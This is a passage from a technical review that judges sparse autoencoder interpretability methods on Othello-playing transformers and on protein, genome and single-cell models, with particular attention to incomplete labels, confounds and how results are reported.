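To measure coverage, researchers start with a list of variables and look for matching features. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (University of California, Los Angeles, 2026), Zhang instead started with the features and asked how many had a simple description. The model played Othello on a 6-by-6 board rather than the standard 8-by-8. For each feature, Zhang trained a decision tree to predict from facts about the game when the feature would fire.

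In the first layer, 35.8% of SAE features had a description with an F1 score above 0.99. The share fell to 6.8% by the sixth layer. Zhang also tested transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce the computation of part of a layer instead of reconstructing its activations. For transcoders, the share fell from 58.1% to 1.8%.

Zhang argues that poor training can't explain the decline, because the model still predicted legal moves with 99.3% to 99.6% accuracy when it used the sparse versions, compared with 99.62% originally. However, tests on synthetic data show that a good reconstruction can use the wrong directions, so preserving the model's predictions doesn't prove that the features are correct.

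The decision trees can also describe features only in terms of the facts on their list. Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine many trees, and concluded that 13% to 20% of features needed facts that weren't on the list. A feature in a late layer may therefore be simple but track a fact missing from the list. A feature that identifies the latest move is easy to describe and requires no knowledge of the board, so the high share in the first layer doesn't show that the SAE has found the board there.

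In Zhang's early experiments for the thesis, TopK SAEs made features harder to interpret because they forced the same number to be active in simple and complicated positions. JumpReLU SAEs let the number vary. On synthetic data, however, TopK's fixed number may have helped it recover the true directions.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for SAEs in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They conclude that SAE features in OthelloGPT are more distinct and better separated than what linear probes find. They base this on heatmaps for each layer. The SAE maps have clear patterns, such as corners and edges in the first layer and more central squares in later layers, while the probe maps look more scattered.

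The two sets of maps measure different things. For the SAEs, Du and colleagues counted how often each square appeared among the features that best classified the board. For the probes, they counted how many of the model's neurons pointed in a similar direction to the probe for each square. A scattered probe map may show that many neurons contribute to each square, but not that the probe mixes squares together. Comparing the two methods would require a score that applies to both, such as coverage, on which probes do much better.

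The threshold for SAE features was also low. Du and colleagues included features with an AUROC above 0.7, but the move number alone predicts whether a square is empty with an AUROC of about 0.8.

Du and colleagues also looked for features that detect stable discs, which can't be flipped for the rest of the game. Finding such features would be interesting because stability depends on future moves, and the model had learned only from random legal play. Some features in the second layer had AUROCs of about 0.95. But the best scores were for corners, where every disc is stable, so a feature that detects an occupied corner would do equally well. They acknowledge that the features may combine simpler facts about corners and edges, and that the results varied between training runs.

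### Tracing circuits and the problem of dense features

Besides matching features to the board, He et al. tried to trace how the model computes them. They calculated how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one on a given input, instead of changing one part of the model and observing the effect on later parts. Such changes are a common way to trace computation, but they can create activations that never occur normally.

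This is fairly simple for attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions in the sequence. If the attention given to each earlier move is held fixed, the output is approximately a weighted sum of earlier features. The calculation is harder for neurons because they are nonlinear. A neuron with input u outputs u × σ(u), where σ(u) acts like a gate. The researchers kept the gate at its actual value and divided u among the earlier features.

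In one example, a third-layer feature indicated who owned six squares. Part of this information came from two moves earlier, when the same player had moved, so "mine" and "yours" still had the same meaning. Another part came from the opponent's last move, when the labels were reversed. The model used different attention components for the two cases, and the one for the opponent's move turned "mine" into "yours". A third part came from the latest move, which had just flipped a disc.

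They also traced how the model recognized that flip. The three largest contributions came from features for three consecutive moves along one line. Attention supplied the colors, and the neurons then combined the information much like a logical "and". The rules of Othello let researchers check whether each step in these examples makes sense, which is much harder in a language model.

The evidence is limited to a few selected inputs, and He and colleagues don't claim to have explained the whole model. In the first example, the three main contributions accounted for only a small part of the feature's strength, although most of the others came from features with similar meanings. To check the approximation for neurons, they compared the five most important contributors to each of 180 features with the five they found by removing features directly. The average overlap was 0.68, measured as the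 number of contributors in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The method can miss contributions that work by switching off an inhibiting neuron.

A more basic problem is that unusually many features were active at once. In some later parts of the model, the number approached 128, the same as the number of dimensions. By comparison, He and colleagues cite 10 to 20 active features for the 512-dimensional language-model layer that Bricken and colleagues studied.

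About 75% of the 1,024 features in each dictionary were dead, meaning they almost never fired. In the densest cases, roughly half of the remaining features would therefore have been active at the same time. With so many active features, near-perfect reconstruction is little evidence that the SAE's directions are the right ones. He and colleagues attribute the density partly to Othello, where many facts about the board are true at once, and partly to a sparsity penalty that was probably too weak.

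### Detecting illegal moves

SAE features can also be useful when no single feature matches a known variable. Cao and colleagues tested whether SAE features make it easier to detect illegal moves in OthelloGPT's input. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and kept the later moves unchanged.

Their detector measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next, and compares the changes just before a move with those that follow it. It needs only legal games to learn what is normal. After an illegal move, the changes tended to be smaller than usual for that stage of the game.

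The detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on the original activations. It worked better for moves that trapped no discs (0.76) than for moves onto occupied squares (0.60). At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it caught 66% of illegal moves but flagged 32% of legal ones.

Cao and colleagues then measured the same steps using the feature strengths of eight types of SAE, each with 8,192 features and roughly 220 active at once. Several types improved on the original activations, and the best, a Gated SAE, raised the AUROC to about 0.75. This figure may be slightly too high because they chose the best type on the same 500 games used to score it.

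A linear probe trained on labeled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the detector uses. The SAE improved a method that works without examples of illegal moves, but closed only about a quarter of the gap between that method and a supervised probe.

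## Tests on protein models

Protein models let researchers test SAEs on a much wider range of concepts than board games do. However, the answer key is less reliable, because biologists have studied some proteins closely and others barely at all.

### Protein language models and Swiss-Prot

A protein language model learns from proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid. To train ESM-2, the model in most of the studies below, its developers hid about 15% of the amino acids and had the model predict them from the rest. ESM-2 received no labels for structure or function, but recognizing a protein's structure and function helps with this task. For example, evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that hold a metal ion in place, so a model that recognizes the binding site can predict a hidden amino acid there more accurately.

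The known answers usually come from Swiss-Prot, the part of the protein database UniProt that experts curate by hand. Its labels cover single positions, such as catalytic and binding sites, as well as short motifs and whole domains. Some recognizable structures have no label, including the hexapeptide beta helix, a kind of coil that one feature found by Simon and Zou seems to detect.

Labels are also incomplete for properties that curators do annotate. Identifying a motif experimentally is slow because researchers have to find protein regions that share a function and then align them. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a specialist database of short motifs contained only about 350 in 2025.

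The scores still treat every unlabeled amino acid as a negative. Suppose a feature detects every binding site of some kind and never fires anywhere else, but curators have labeled only a third of the sites. The feature's measured precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.5. Simon and Zou count a match only when the F1 score is above 0.5, so this feature would not count as a match even though it makes no errors.

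Missing labels can also make a feature look better than it is. If curators have labeled a binding site only in well-studied proteins, a feature that detects the site only in those proteins will appear to detect every case.

### How much of Swiss-Prot the features recover

Simon and Zou tested the SAE features of ESM2-8M, the version of ESM-2 with 8 million parameters, against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. The table shows the highest counts they found in any layer.

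| | Features or neurons that match a concept | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 2,548 of 10,240 | 143 of 433 (33%) |
| Raw neurons | 46 of 320 | 15 of 433 (3%) |
| SAE features, shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The SAE found a third of the biological concepts on the list, and the other 290 had no feature above the threshold. The number of features could be misread as thousands of concepts, but if both maximums come from the same layer, there were about 18 features for each matched concept.

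The 2,548 may also include some features more than once. In their methods section, Simon and Zou describe counting feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matched two concepts would count twice. This could help explain why 2,548 would be 25% of the features in one layer, while they report that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of features across the layers.

Some of the duplication reflects real differences between features. Simon and Zou examined three features for the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One fires on the section just before the site's catalytic loop, and the other two fire on different areas near the loop. All three can match the same label because Simon and Zou calculate recall per domain.

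In other cases, the label is too narrow. Three features matched the label for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to import nutrients. One had an F1 score of 0.998 and is specific to these receptors. The other two scored 0.79 and 0.61 because they respond to similar barrels in many proteins. "Beta barrel" would describe these two better, so a score above 0.5 doesn't establish what a feature means.

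The way researchers calculate recall has a large effect on these results. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) scored SAE features in two ways, using Boltz-2, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. The share of concepts with an F1 score of at least 0.5 was 29.1% when recall was counted per token (usually one amino acid) and 53.2% when it was counted per complex of molecules. For raw neurons from a larger ESM-2 model, the share rose from 0.8% to 19.7%. The more lenient rule nearly doubled the SAE's result but multiplied the neurons' result by about 25. A recovery rate of 33% under per-domain recall is not comparable with coverage in chess or Othello.

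The shuffled-weights control supports the idea that the biological matches reflect something ESM-2 learned. SAEs trained on the shuffled model had no features that matched Swiss-Prot concepts, but they had hundreds for individual amino acids. Features for single amino acids are little evidence of learning, because even a shuffled network starts by giving each amino acid its own list of numbers, which an SAE can pick out.

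Such detectors may account for some of the features without a Swiss-Prot label. Others may respond to biology that curators haven't annotated, or may be products of the SAE's training. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou used an automated method like those used for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 1,200 features, then predicted how strongly each would activate on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

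The descriptions worked almost equally well whether or not a feature matched Swiss-Prot, with a correlation of 0.11 between the two scores. But Claude also saw Swiss-Prot information about the new proteins, so it may have succeeded partly by recognizing related proteins. The test also used only the feature's highest activation in each protein, so a description could pass without identifying where in the protein the feature fires.

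### Whether the SAE or the protein model sets the limit

A concept can be missing because the SAE failed to isolate it or because ESM2-8M never learned it. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) compared ESM2-8M with ESM2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and supplies the representations for the structure predictor ESMFold. They trained a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on each model and tested 476 concepts using Simon and Zou's method.

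The TopK and Matryoshka SAEs for the larger model each recovered 233 concepts (48.9%). For the smaller model, TopK recovered 95 and Matryoshka 72. Ranges in the table give the results for the two designs.

| Type of concept | Number tested | Recovered from ESM2-3B | Recovered from ESM2-8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 75–76% | 20–28% |
| Regions | 55 | 35–36% | 18–24% |
| Motifs | 37 | 14–16% | 5–8% |
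| Zinc fingers | 15 | 33% | 13% |
| All concepts | 476 | 49% | 15–20% |

Changing the protein model made much more difference than changing the SAE, which suggests that the smaller model was a major limit. Most of the gain came from domains. Without them, recovery rises from about 10% to only 17% or 18%. This may be because domains recur in many related proteins, and a larger model can learn to recognize more groups of relatives. Parsan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns of amino acids that evolve together, rather than learn the physics of proteins.

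However, the SAE settings may have put the smaller model at a disadvantage. All four SAEs had 20,480 features with 100 active at a time, but the activations have 320 dimensions in ESM2-8M and 2,560 in ESM2-3B. For the smaller model, the number of active features was almost a third of the number of dimensions, which is not very sparse. Simon and Zou recovered 33% of their concepts from ESM2-8M, compared with 15% to 20% for Parsan and colleagues. Simon and Zou used a different list of concepts and kept the best of 20 SAEs per layer, but the gap suggests that ESM2-8M represents more concepts than Parsan and colleagues' SAEs found.

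Linear probes for the missing domains would help show how much of the gap is due to the SAEs.

Other experiments suggest that SAEs keep most of the information even when they don't isolate it. When Parsan and colleagues gave ESMFold only the last layer of ESM2-3B, the typical error in its predicted structures was 2.9 ångströms, a unit about the size of an atom. Replacing that layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised the error to 3.2, while removing all of ESM2-3B's representations raised it to 15.1. The test used only 17 proteins, and the difference between 2.9 and 3.2 is well within the variation among them.

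In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found the same with linear probes. They used a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 and tested four properties, including a protein's location in the cell and its stability under heat. Probes on all the SAE features did about as well as probes on the original activations, and slightly better for local structures such as helices. The larger loss probably comes from requiring a single feature to match each concept, as with helices in Boltz-1.

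### Families, sites and shapes

A feature can match a Swiss-Prot annotation either because it has captured a general property or only because it has learned to recognize a group of related proteins. Adams and colleagues tested for the second possibility by calling a feature family-specific if its activation strength could identify members of one protein family with an F1 score above 0.7. One such feature activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics such as penicillin, but only weakly on similar helices in other proteins.

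Family-specific features were most common in the early and middle layers of ESM-2. They also became more common when Adams and colleagues allowed the SAE fewer active features or gave it a larger dictionary. Their number therefore depends on the SAE as well as on the protein model.

Gujral and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with SAEs trained on representations of whole proteins as well as single amino acids. MIT News reports that the features were most likely to encode a protein's family and certain functions, including metabolic processes. Many of the whole-protein features closely matched terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard hierarchy of gene functions.

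A feature that matches a label may be recognizing a protein family rather than the property the label describes. If every member of a family binds zinc at the same position, a feature that recognizes the family at that position will also match the zinc-binding label. It may fail on an unrelated protein that binds zinc in a different way. Holding out whole families would test this. Simon and Zou chose proteins at random and split them in half, so close relatives could appear in both halves. Adams and colleagues reduced this problem in their family analysis by grouping proteins with at least 30% sequence identity.

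Adams and colleagues also checked whether SAE features could reveal mechanisms that biologists already understand. They trained a linear probe on the features to predict where in the cell a protein ends up, then looked at the features with the largest weights. For proteins in the nucleus, these included a feature for a known two-part signal that directs proteins there. The feature fires on both parts, even though the number of amino acids between them varies. For proteins outside the cell, the top feature marked the point where the cell cuts the export signal off the protein. The probe's labels covered only where each protein ends up, so the signal's position within the protein came from the features.

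The same method also found shortcuts. In the fourth layer, the top feature for predicting helices detected proline, an amino acid that often appears where a helix ends. The top feature for disordered regions detected the start of the chain, which is often disordered. Another feature, which fired on runs of the amino acid alanine, helped predict that a protein is in a membrane, and Adams and colleagues could not explain why. Without known mechanisms for comparison, a researcher might not be able to tell which of these features reflect real biology.

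Labels for families and domains are too coarse to describe features that fire on only a few positions. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) instead describes features using the shape of the protein chain. For each SAE feature in ESM2-8M, the researchers trained a classifier to predict where the feature fires. Its inputs were 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 amino acids, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists, along with some information about their chemistry.

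This method, together with database labels, recurring sequence patterns and position in the chain, gave 87% to 95% of features a statistically significant annotation, depending on the layer. That is far higher than the share of features with a Swiss-Prot label, but the standard is much lower. Position in the chain alone was significant for 62% to 79% of features.

Local shape is related to most features but predicts few of them well. The researchers measured the predictions with PR-AUC, which averages a classifier's precision over different levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.01 here because a typical feature fires on about 1% of amino acids. Of the features with a significant geometric annotation, 82% to 95% scored below 0.3, and only 2% to 6% scored above 0.6.

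Geometry was more useful for distinguishing features with the same database label. Four features matched the label for one domain found in histidine kinases and related proteins, but they activated on different parts of it. This is further evidence that features matching the same label can reflect finer distinctions rather than duplicate each other.

Most of the structures came from AlphaFold, which predicts them from protein sequences. A feature and an AlphaFold structure could therefore agree because both reflect the same patterns in related sequences. The researchers repeated the analysis with experimentally determined structures, but only for a small set of proteins and features.

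### Labels in training and generated descriptions

To test whether an SAE can discover concepts, researchers have to keep the labels out of its training. Simon and Zou trained their SAEs without labels, but they used Swiss-Prot scores on 135 concepts to choose the best SAE for each layer. This gives the chosen SAEs a small advantage, even though they calculated the final scores on different proteins.

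*ProtSAE* (2025) is much further from an independent test because it uses the labels during training. The method reserves one feature for each concept on a list and trains a classifier to predict the concept from labeled proteins. The reserved feature uses the classifier's direction, and the method adjusts only its length to improve the reconstruction. If the classifier predicts that the concept is present, the method also forces the feature to be at least as strong as the average of the unreserved features. Another term in the loss encourages the reserved features to follow known relationships between concepts, such as one function being a type of another.

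ProtSAE's reserved features match the concepts better than ordinary SAE features do, as we would expect from supervised training. The result shows that an SAE can include a set of labeled concepts and still reconstruct the activations well. To test whether ProtSAE can also discover concepts, researchers could leave some out of training and check whether the unreserved features recover them.

The largest collection of protein features uses labels only after training, but the way it uses them also makes independent testing difficult. In 2026, the research organization Biohub released SAEs for ESMC, a family of protein models with up to 6 billion parameters. According to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, its most closely studied SAE has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each amino acid. Biohub used this SAE to build an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins.

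AI agents wrote a description of every feature. According to Biohub, the agents related the features to known biology from protein databases. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) identify the language model as GPT-5 and count 3,096 descriptions for structural motifs, 2,984 for sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 for catalytic functions.

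These counts are not recovery rates. Every feature has a description, so having one doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. The agents also drew on the kinds of databases that researchers would normally use as the answer key. A stronger test would use each description to predict where its feature fires on new proteins, then compare the accuracy with that of descriptions assigned to the wrong features.

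Hu and colleagues show that the features themselves contain useful information. They trained a linear classifier to sort microbial enzymes into 161 groups according to the reactions they catalyze. The classifier was right 78.9% of the time with only the 64 strongest features for each protein, and 85.6% of the time when the strengths of the features were added. A classifier that used three-letter fragments of the sequence was right 57.3% of the time, and BLASTp, a standard tool that looks for similar known proteins, was right 80.5% of the time.

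The classifier never uses the descriptions, so its accuracy would be the same if they were all wrong. The main comparison also leaves out a classifier trained on ESMC's original activations, so it doesn't show whether the SAE improved on them.

### When a false alarm is a missing label

Features can sometimes help find labels missing from the database used as the answer key. Simon and Zou found a feature that fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif in a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot. In that protein, the sequence around the position where the feature fired closely resembled the labeled motifs, and InterPro, which combines several other sources, listed a Nudix motif for it. Another feature similarly identified a protein-cutting domain, peptidase S1, that was missing from Swiss-Prot but present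 in InterPro.

In a third, less certain case, one feature fires near the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule and a magnesium ion. Most of these enzymes have no binding-site labels, so Simon and Zou used the labeled sites in one protein to suggest where the sites might be in the others. They note that these suggestions need further validation.

Three selected cases don't show how often an apparent false alarm is a missing label. To estimate that, researchers could take a random sample of a feature's apparent false alarms, mix in similar positions where the feature didn't fire, and have biologists check them all without knowing which are which. The comparison is needed because biologists might find a plausible explanation for almost any site.

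In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) ask which features are reliable enough to annotate proteins. They compare each feature with more than 20 label sources and check whether the sites where it fires have similar local structures. Agreement between several sources makes a new label more plausible, but the sources are not fully independent. InterPro, for example, relies heavily on sequence similarities, which ESM-2 also learns from.

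Laboratory experiments can provide more direct evidence. To test a suggested binding site, researchers could determine the protein's structure with the molecule attached. They could also mutate the relevant amino acids and measure whether binding weakens. They would need to check that the mutated protein still folds normally, because a mutation that destabilizes the protein could also weaken binding.

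Existing mutation experiments provide a broader check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) compares features that match functional labels with measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Proteins tended to lose more function when a mutation weakened such a feature at more positions. The researchers did not use the mutation measurements to train the SAEs. The correlation supports a link between the features and protein function, but it can't confirm an individual missing label, because a mutation can damage a protein in many ways.

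## Tests on genome and single-cell models

A genome model learns from DNA, written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. A single-cell model learns from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. As with proteins, the labels for both are incomplete, and many of them can be confused with simple properties of the input.

### What the labels record

In animals and plants, many genes alternate between exons, which the cell keeps in the finished RNA, and introns, which it cuts out. These labels are fairly reliable because researchers can sequence the finished RNA and compare it with the DNA.

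A transcription factor is a protein that binds to DNA and raises or lowers the activity of genes. Each one binds best to a short pattern of DNA letters, called its binding motif. A match to the motif doesn't show that the factor binds there. A specific six-letter sequence should occur by chance about once in 4,096 positions, or roughly 700,000 times in the human genome. In any one type of cell, a factor binds to only some of its possible sites.

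A prophage is viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Programs that detect prophages rely largely on resemblance to known viruses, so they can miss unfamiliar ones.

The main labels for single-cell models are gene pathways, such as the group of genes involved in copying DNA before a cell divides. Researchers label a feature by checking whether the genes that activate it most strongly belong to the same pathway.

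### Features from Evo 2

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues introduced the genome model Evo 2 in a 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Like a language model, it learned to predict the next letter, without annotations.

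The interpretability company Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The SAE turns 4,096 dimensions into 32,768 features, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026). Half of the SAE's training data came from bacteria and other prokaryotes, and half from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

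To match features to annotations, the researchers compared stretches of DNA with and without a given annotation and looked for features that were more active in the first group. They highlighted these matches:

| Feature | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 19746 | Prophages |
| 15680 | Protein-coding regions, in both humans and bacteria |
| 28339 | Introns |
| 1050 | The first letters of an exon after an intron |
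| 25666 | The last letter of an exon before an intron |
| 24278 (from a separate SAE trained only on eukaryotes) | Mutations that shift the reading frame or end the protein early |

They also found features for several kinds of RNA gene, for helices and sheets in the proteins that the DNA encodes, and for patterns that resemble known binding motifs.

The preprint illustrates these matches with selected stretches of DNA and doesn't say what share of known annotations the SAE recovered. Goodfire explains in *Interpreting Evo 2* that it focused on layer 26 because that layer had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. It also mentions a large comparison that used Simon and Zou's per-domain F1 score, but gives no figures. The researchers therefore selected the layer, the features and the examples partly because they looked promising. This is a reasonable way to explore a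 model, but it can't show how often the method fails.

Selective reporting is common in genomics. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods. Most of these papers reported only one to three successful examples, and 86% used a single method. Fewer than 3% tested their interpretations in the laboratory.

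An outside group has since scored the prophage feature, feature 19746, on *LAMBDA*, a benchmark that tests how well genome models detect prophages. The feature's average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on Evo 2. This is a strong result for one feature of an SAE trained without labels. However, the feature fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes but was noisy or fired mostly outside prophages in others.

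It is also unclear exactly what the feature detects. Many bacteria recognize viruses using short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, which they keep in parts of the genome called CRISPR arrays. A repeated sequence separates each spacer from the next. Feature 19746 fires on these spacers, but it also fires when researchers scramble the letters in them. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not just memorized viral sequences. The feature may instead mark any DNA that looks foreign to the bacterium. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the feature on genes that a bacterium recently acquired from other bacteria.

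The features for exon boundaries should be compared with a simple rule. Almost every intron begins with GT and ends with AG, so a detector that looked only for these pairs would find nearly all the boundaries. But each pair also occurs by chance about once in 16 positions, so nearly all its detections would be wrong. High precision, unlike high recall alone, would therefore be good evidence that a feature captures more than these pairs.

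Brixi and colleagues also used these features to map exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. A distantly related species would be a harder test, because mammoth genes closely resemble those of other mammals and the training data included the human genome.

### Scores across many annotations

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) tested SAEs more systematically. The researchers built a benchmark from human genome annotations and used Evo 2 as their main example. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 of those 42 had an F1 score above 0.7.

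This is much better evidence than a set of selected examples because the study includes the 13 of 55 evaluations in which the SAE did no better than the raw embeddings. But beating raw embeddings is a fairly low standard, because an SAE usually has many more features that could match a label. Supervised probes would be a stricter comparison.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the SAE. Features from intermediate layers did best, whereas Goodfire used a layer it describes as relatively late. Training on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved the recovery of human annotations. An SAE trained on different data might therefore find a concept that the first one missed in the same genome model.

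Smaller models also have features that match annotations, but the evidence is weaker. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome, and compared the features with predicted binding sites on chromosome 14. Some features detected single letters of DNA, and others matched the binding motifs of transcription factors. Both kinds tended to have good precision, but their recall varied.

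The features for single letters, like those for single amino acids in protein models, are little evidence that the model learned anything. The features for binding motifs are more interesting, but Guan and colleagues don't report comparing them with features from a model with random weights or with a simple measure of which letters are common nearby.

Two studies trained SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer, another family of genome models. *Decode-gLM* (2025) trained them on several layers and model sizes and identified more than 100 functional annotations. *Hidden State Genomics* (2026) trained them on all 24 layers of a model with 500 million parameters and found that correlations between features and regulatory annotations were inconsistent from layer to layer. The results are compatible, because an annotation needs only one good match to count in the first study, while consistency requires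 similar matches in many layers.

*Hidden State Genomics* concludes that the model represents detailed local patterns in DNA better than regulation involving many distant parts of the genome. That would limit what any SAE trained on the model could find.

### A viral feature that exposed contaminated data

The most unusual result in *Decode-gLM* is a feature for an enhancer from cytomegalovirus (CMV). An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity. The developers of Nucleotide Transformer had excluded viral genomes from its training data, so the model should have had little chance to learn this enhancer. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases, which contained viral sequences among the DNA of other organisms.

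This is a stronger test than matching features to existing labels. When researchers search thousands of features for the best match to an exon label, they expect a match and may find one by chance. Here, the feature suggested that viral DNA was present where nobody had labeled it, which conflicted with what the researchers believed about the training data. They could check this by looking at the sequences, and a chance match would probably not have led them to real contamination.

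The finding is also an example of discovery, the main purpose of SAEs according to their supporters. The researchers learned something about the data that wasn't in their list of annotations. But they needed an existing label to recognize the enhancer, so the example doesn't show that they could have interpreted unknown biology.

We also can't tell from one success how often surprising features lead to real discoveries. Researchers could estimate this by adding known foreign sequences to a model's training data and asking another team to find them using the SAE, without telling that team what was added. A direct search for known viral sequences would be a useful baseline, since it might find the same contamination with much less effort.

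The researchers also examined a randomly initialized model and concluded that the trained model's features came from training. This control matters more for the 100 other annotations than for the CMV enhancer, which the contaminated data confirm independently.

### Base composition, repeats and shared ancestry

The share of letters that are G or C varies across DNA, and this alone can make a feature appear to recognize a binding motif. Suppose a motif is six letters long, all G or C. In a region where 40% of the letters are G or C, split equally, the motif occurs by chance at 0.2⁶ of positions, or about 1 in 16,000. In a region where 60% are, it occurs at 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. The motif is therefore about 11 times as common in the second region, where a feature that detected only GC-rich DNA would be active.

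Ali (2026) trained SAEs on two genome models, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2, in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*. Comparing the features with known motifs in the usual way produced hundreds of false matches, which came from GC content and repeated sequences. Ali therefore compared sequences with similar composition and distinguished places where a transcription factor binds from places that merely contain its motif. Some features passed this stricter test, and removing them changed the model's predictions.

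Repeated sequences are a form of shared ancestry. Much of the human genome consists of old copies of DNA that spread to new places in the genome, and some families of these copies have hundreds of thousands of members. If a motif occurs in one of these families, a feature that recognizes the whole family will also match the motif. Splitting the data by chromosome doesn't prevent this, because members of a family appear on many chromosomes. Researchers would need to keep each family on one side of the split, or check whether the feature also detects the motif outside the repeats.

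Genes have relatives too, both within a genome and across species. A feature that seems to detect a function may therefore be responding only to one group of related genes, as in the protein models. Mammoths share ancestry with other mammals, which creates another version of this problem.

Composition can also distort the results of methods other than SAEs. Zhou, Huang and Li tested five methods that estimate how much each letter in a sequence contributes to a prediction. They applied the methods to three genome models trained to predict whether a transcription factor binds to a sequence, then checked whether the highest-scoring stretch overlapped with the known binding site. On one model, the typical overlap was more than half for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, but close to zero for SP1, which binds GC-rich DNA, and TBP, which binds AT-rich DNA.

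The choice of negative examples may partly explain these results. The researchers matched them by chromosome and length but don't describe matching them by composition, so a model could have predicted binding partly from the overall share of each letter, and no short stretch would then explain the prediction. Consistent with this, removing the supposedly most important letters had little effect on the predictions for SP1 and TBP. The known binding sites are ground truth about the input, but a model that uses a shortcut can predict correctly without relying on them.

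*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that genome models rely on composition. Cheng and Zhang used bacterial promoters, the sequences where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA. These promoters often contain two short motifs a fixed distance apart. If a mutation weakens one motif, an AT-rich stretch can compensate, but only if it is in the right place. They compared sequences with the stretch in the right place to sequences made of the same letters with the stretch in the wrong place.

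Five genome models gave the correct version of a sequence a higher probability in only 40% to 52% of cases, about the same as guessing. A scoring rule with about 100 parameters succeeded in 98% of cases. In the three models examined further, the probability of a sequence rose steadily with its share of A and T (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96).

If a model represents only that promoters are AT-rich, an SAE can't recover a feature for the correct position of this stretch. But the test doesn't prove that the information is missing, because it uses the total probability of a sequence, and a model could represent the position without changing that total much. The version of Evo 2 in the test also had only 1 billion parameters. A linear probe for the position of the stretch would be a better guide to what an SAE should find.

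Genome models learn regulation poorly, plausibly because learning it does little to improve their predictions of DNA letters. In a 2026 review, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues explain that evolution tends to preserve what regulatory DNA does more than its exact letters. Many different sequences can do the same job, and the letters that matter are rare compared with the background. In proteins, by contrast, evolution constrains many individual positions.

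Models trained directly on laboratory measurements of gene activity may be better subjects for this kind of test. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* trained SAEs on early layers of one such model, Borzoi, and found features for the motifs of proteins that bind to DNA and RNA, and for transposable elements, a major source of repeated DNA. Because both kinds of feature appear in one dictionary, it is important to check that a motif feature isn't just responding to a repeat. Nagai and colleagues also note that SAE features often capture fragments or mixtures of concepts, and that most of the evidence for their meaning is indirect.

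### Pathways in Geneformer and scGPT

Geneformer and scGPT are models of gene activity, each trained on roughly 30 million cells. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, and scGPT receives the activity levels themselves. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models. The SAEs had 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

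For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was strongest and tested whether they overlapped with groups of genes in five databases more than chance would predict. They overlapped with at least one group for 52.4% of the Geneformer features and 31.0% of the scGPT features. One Geneformer feature, for example, was strongest on genes involved in cell division.

The total number of features is a poor measure of how many concepts Geneformer represents. It is the sum of 18 separate dictionaries, and Kendiukhov set the size of each at 4,608 features. The same concept could be counted more than once if it appears in several layers with a different direction in each.

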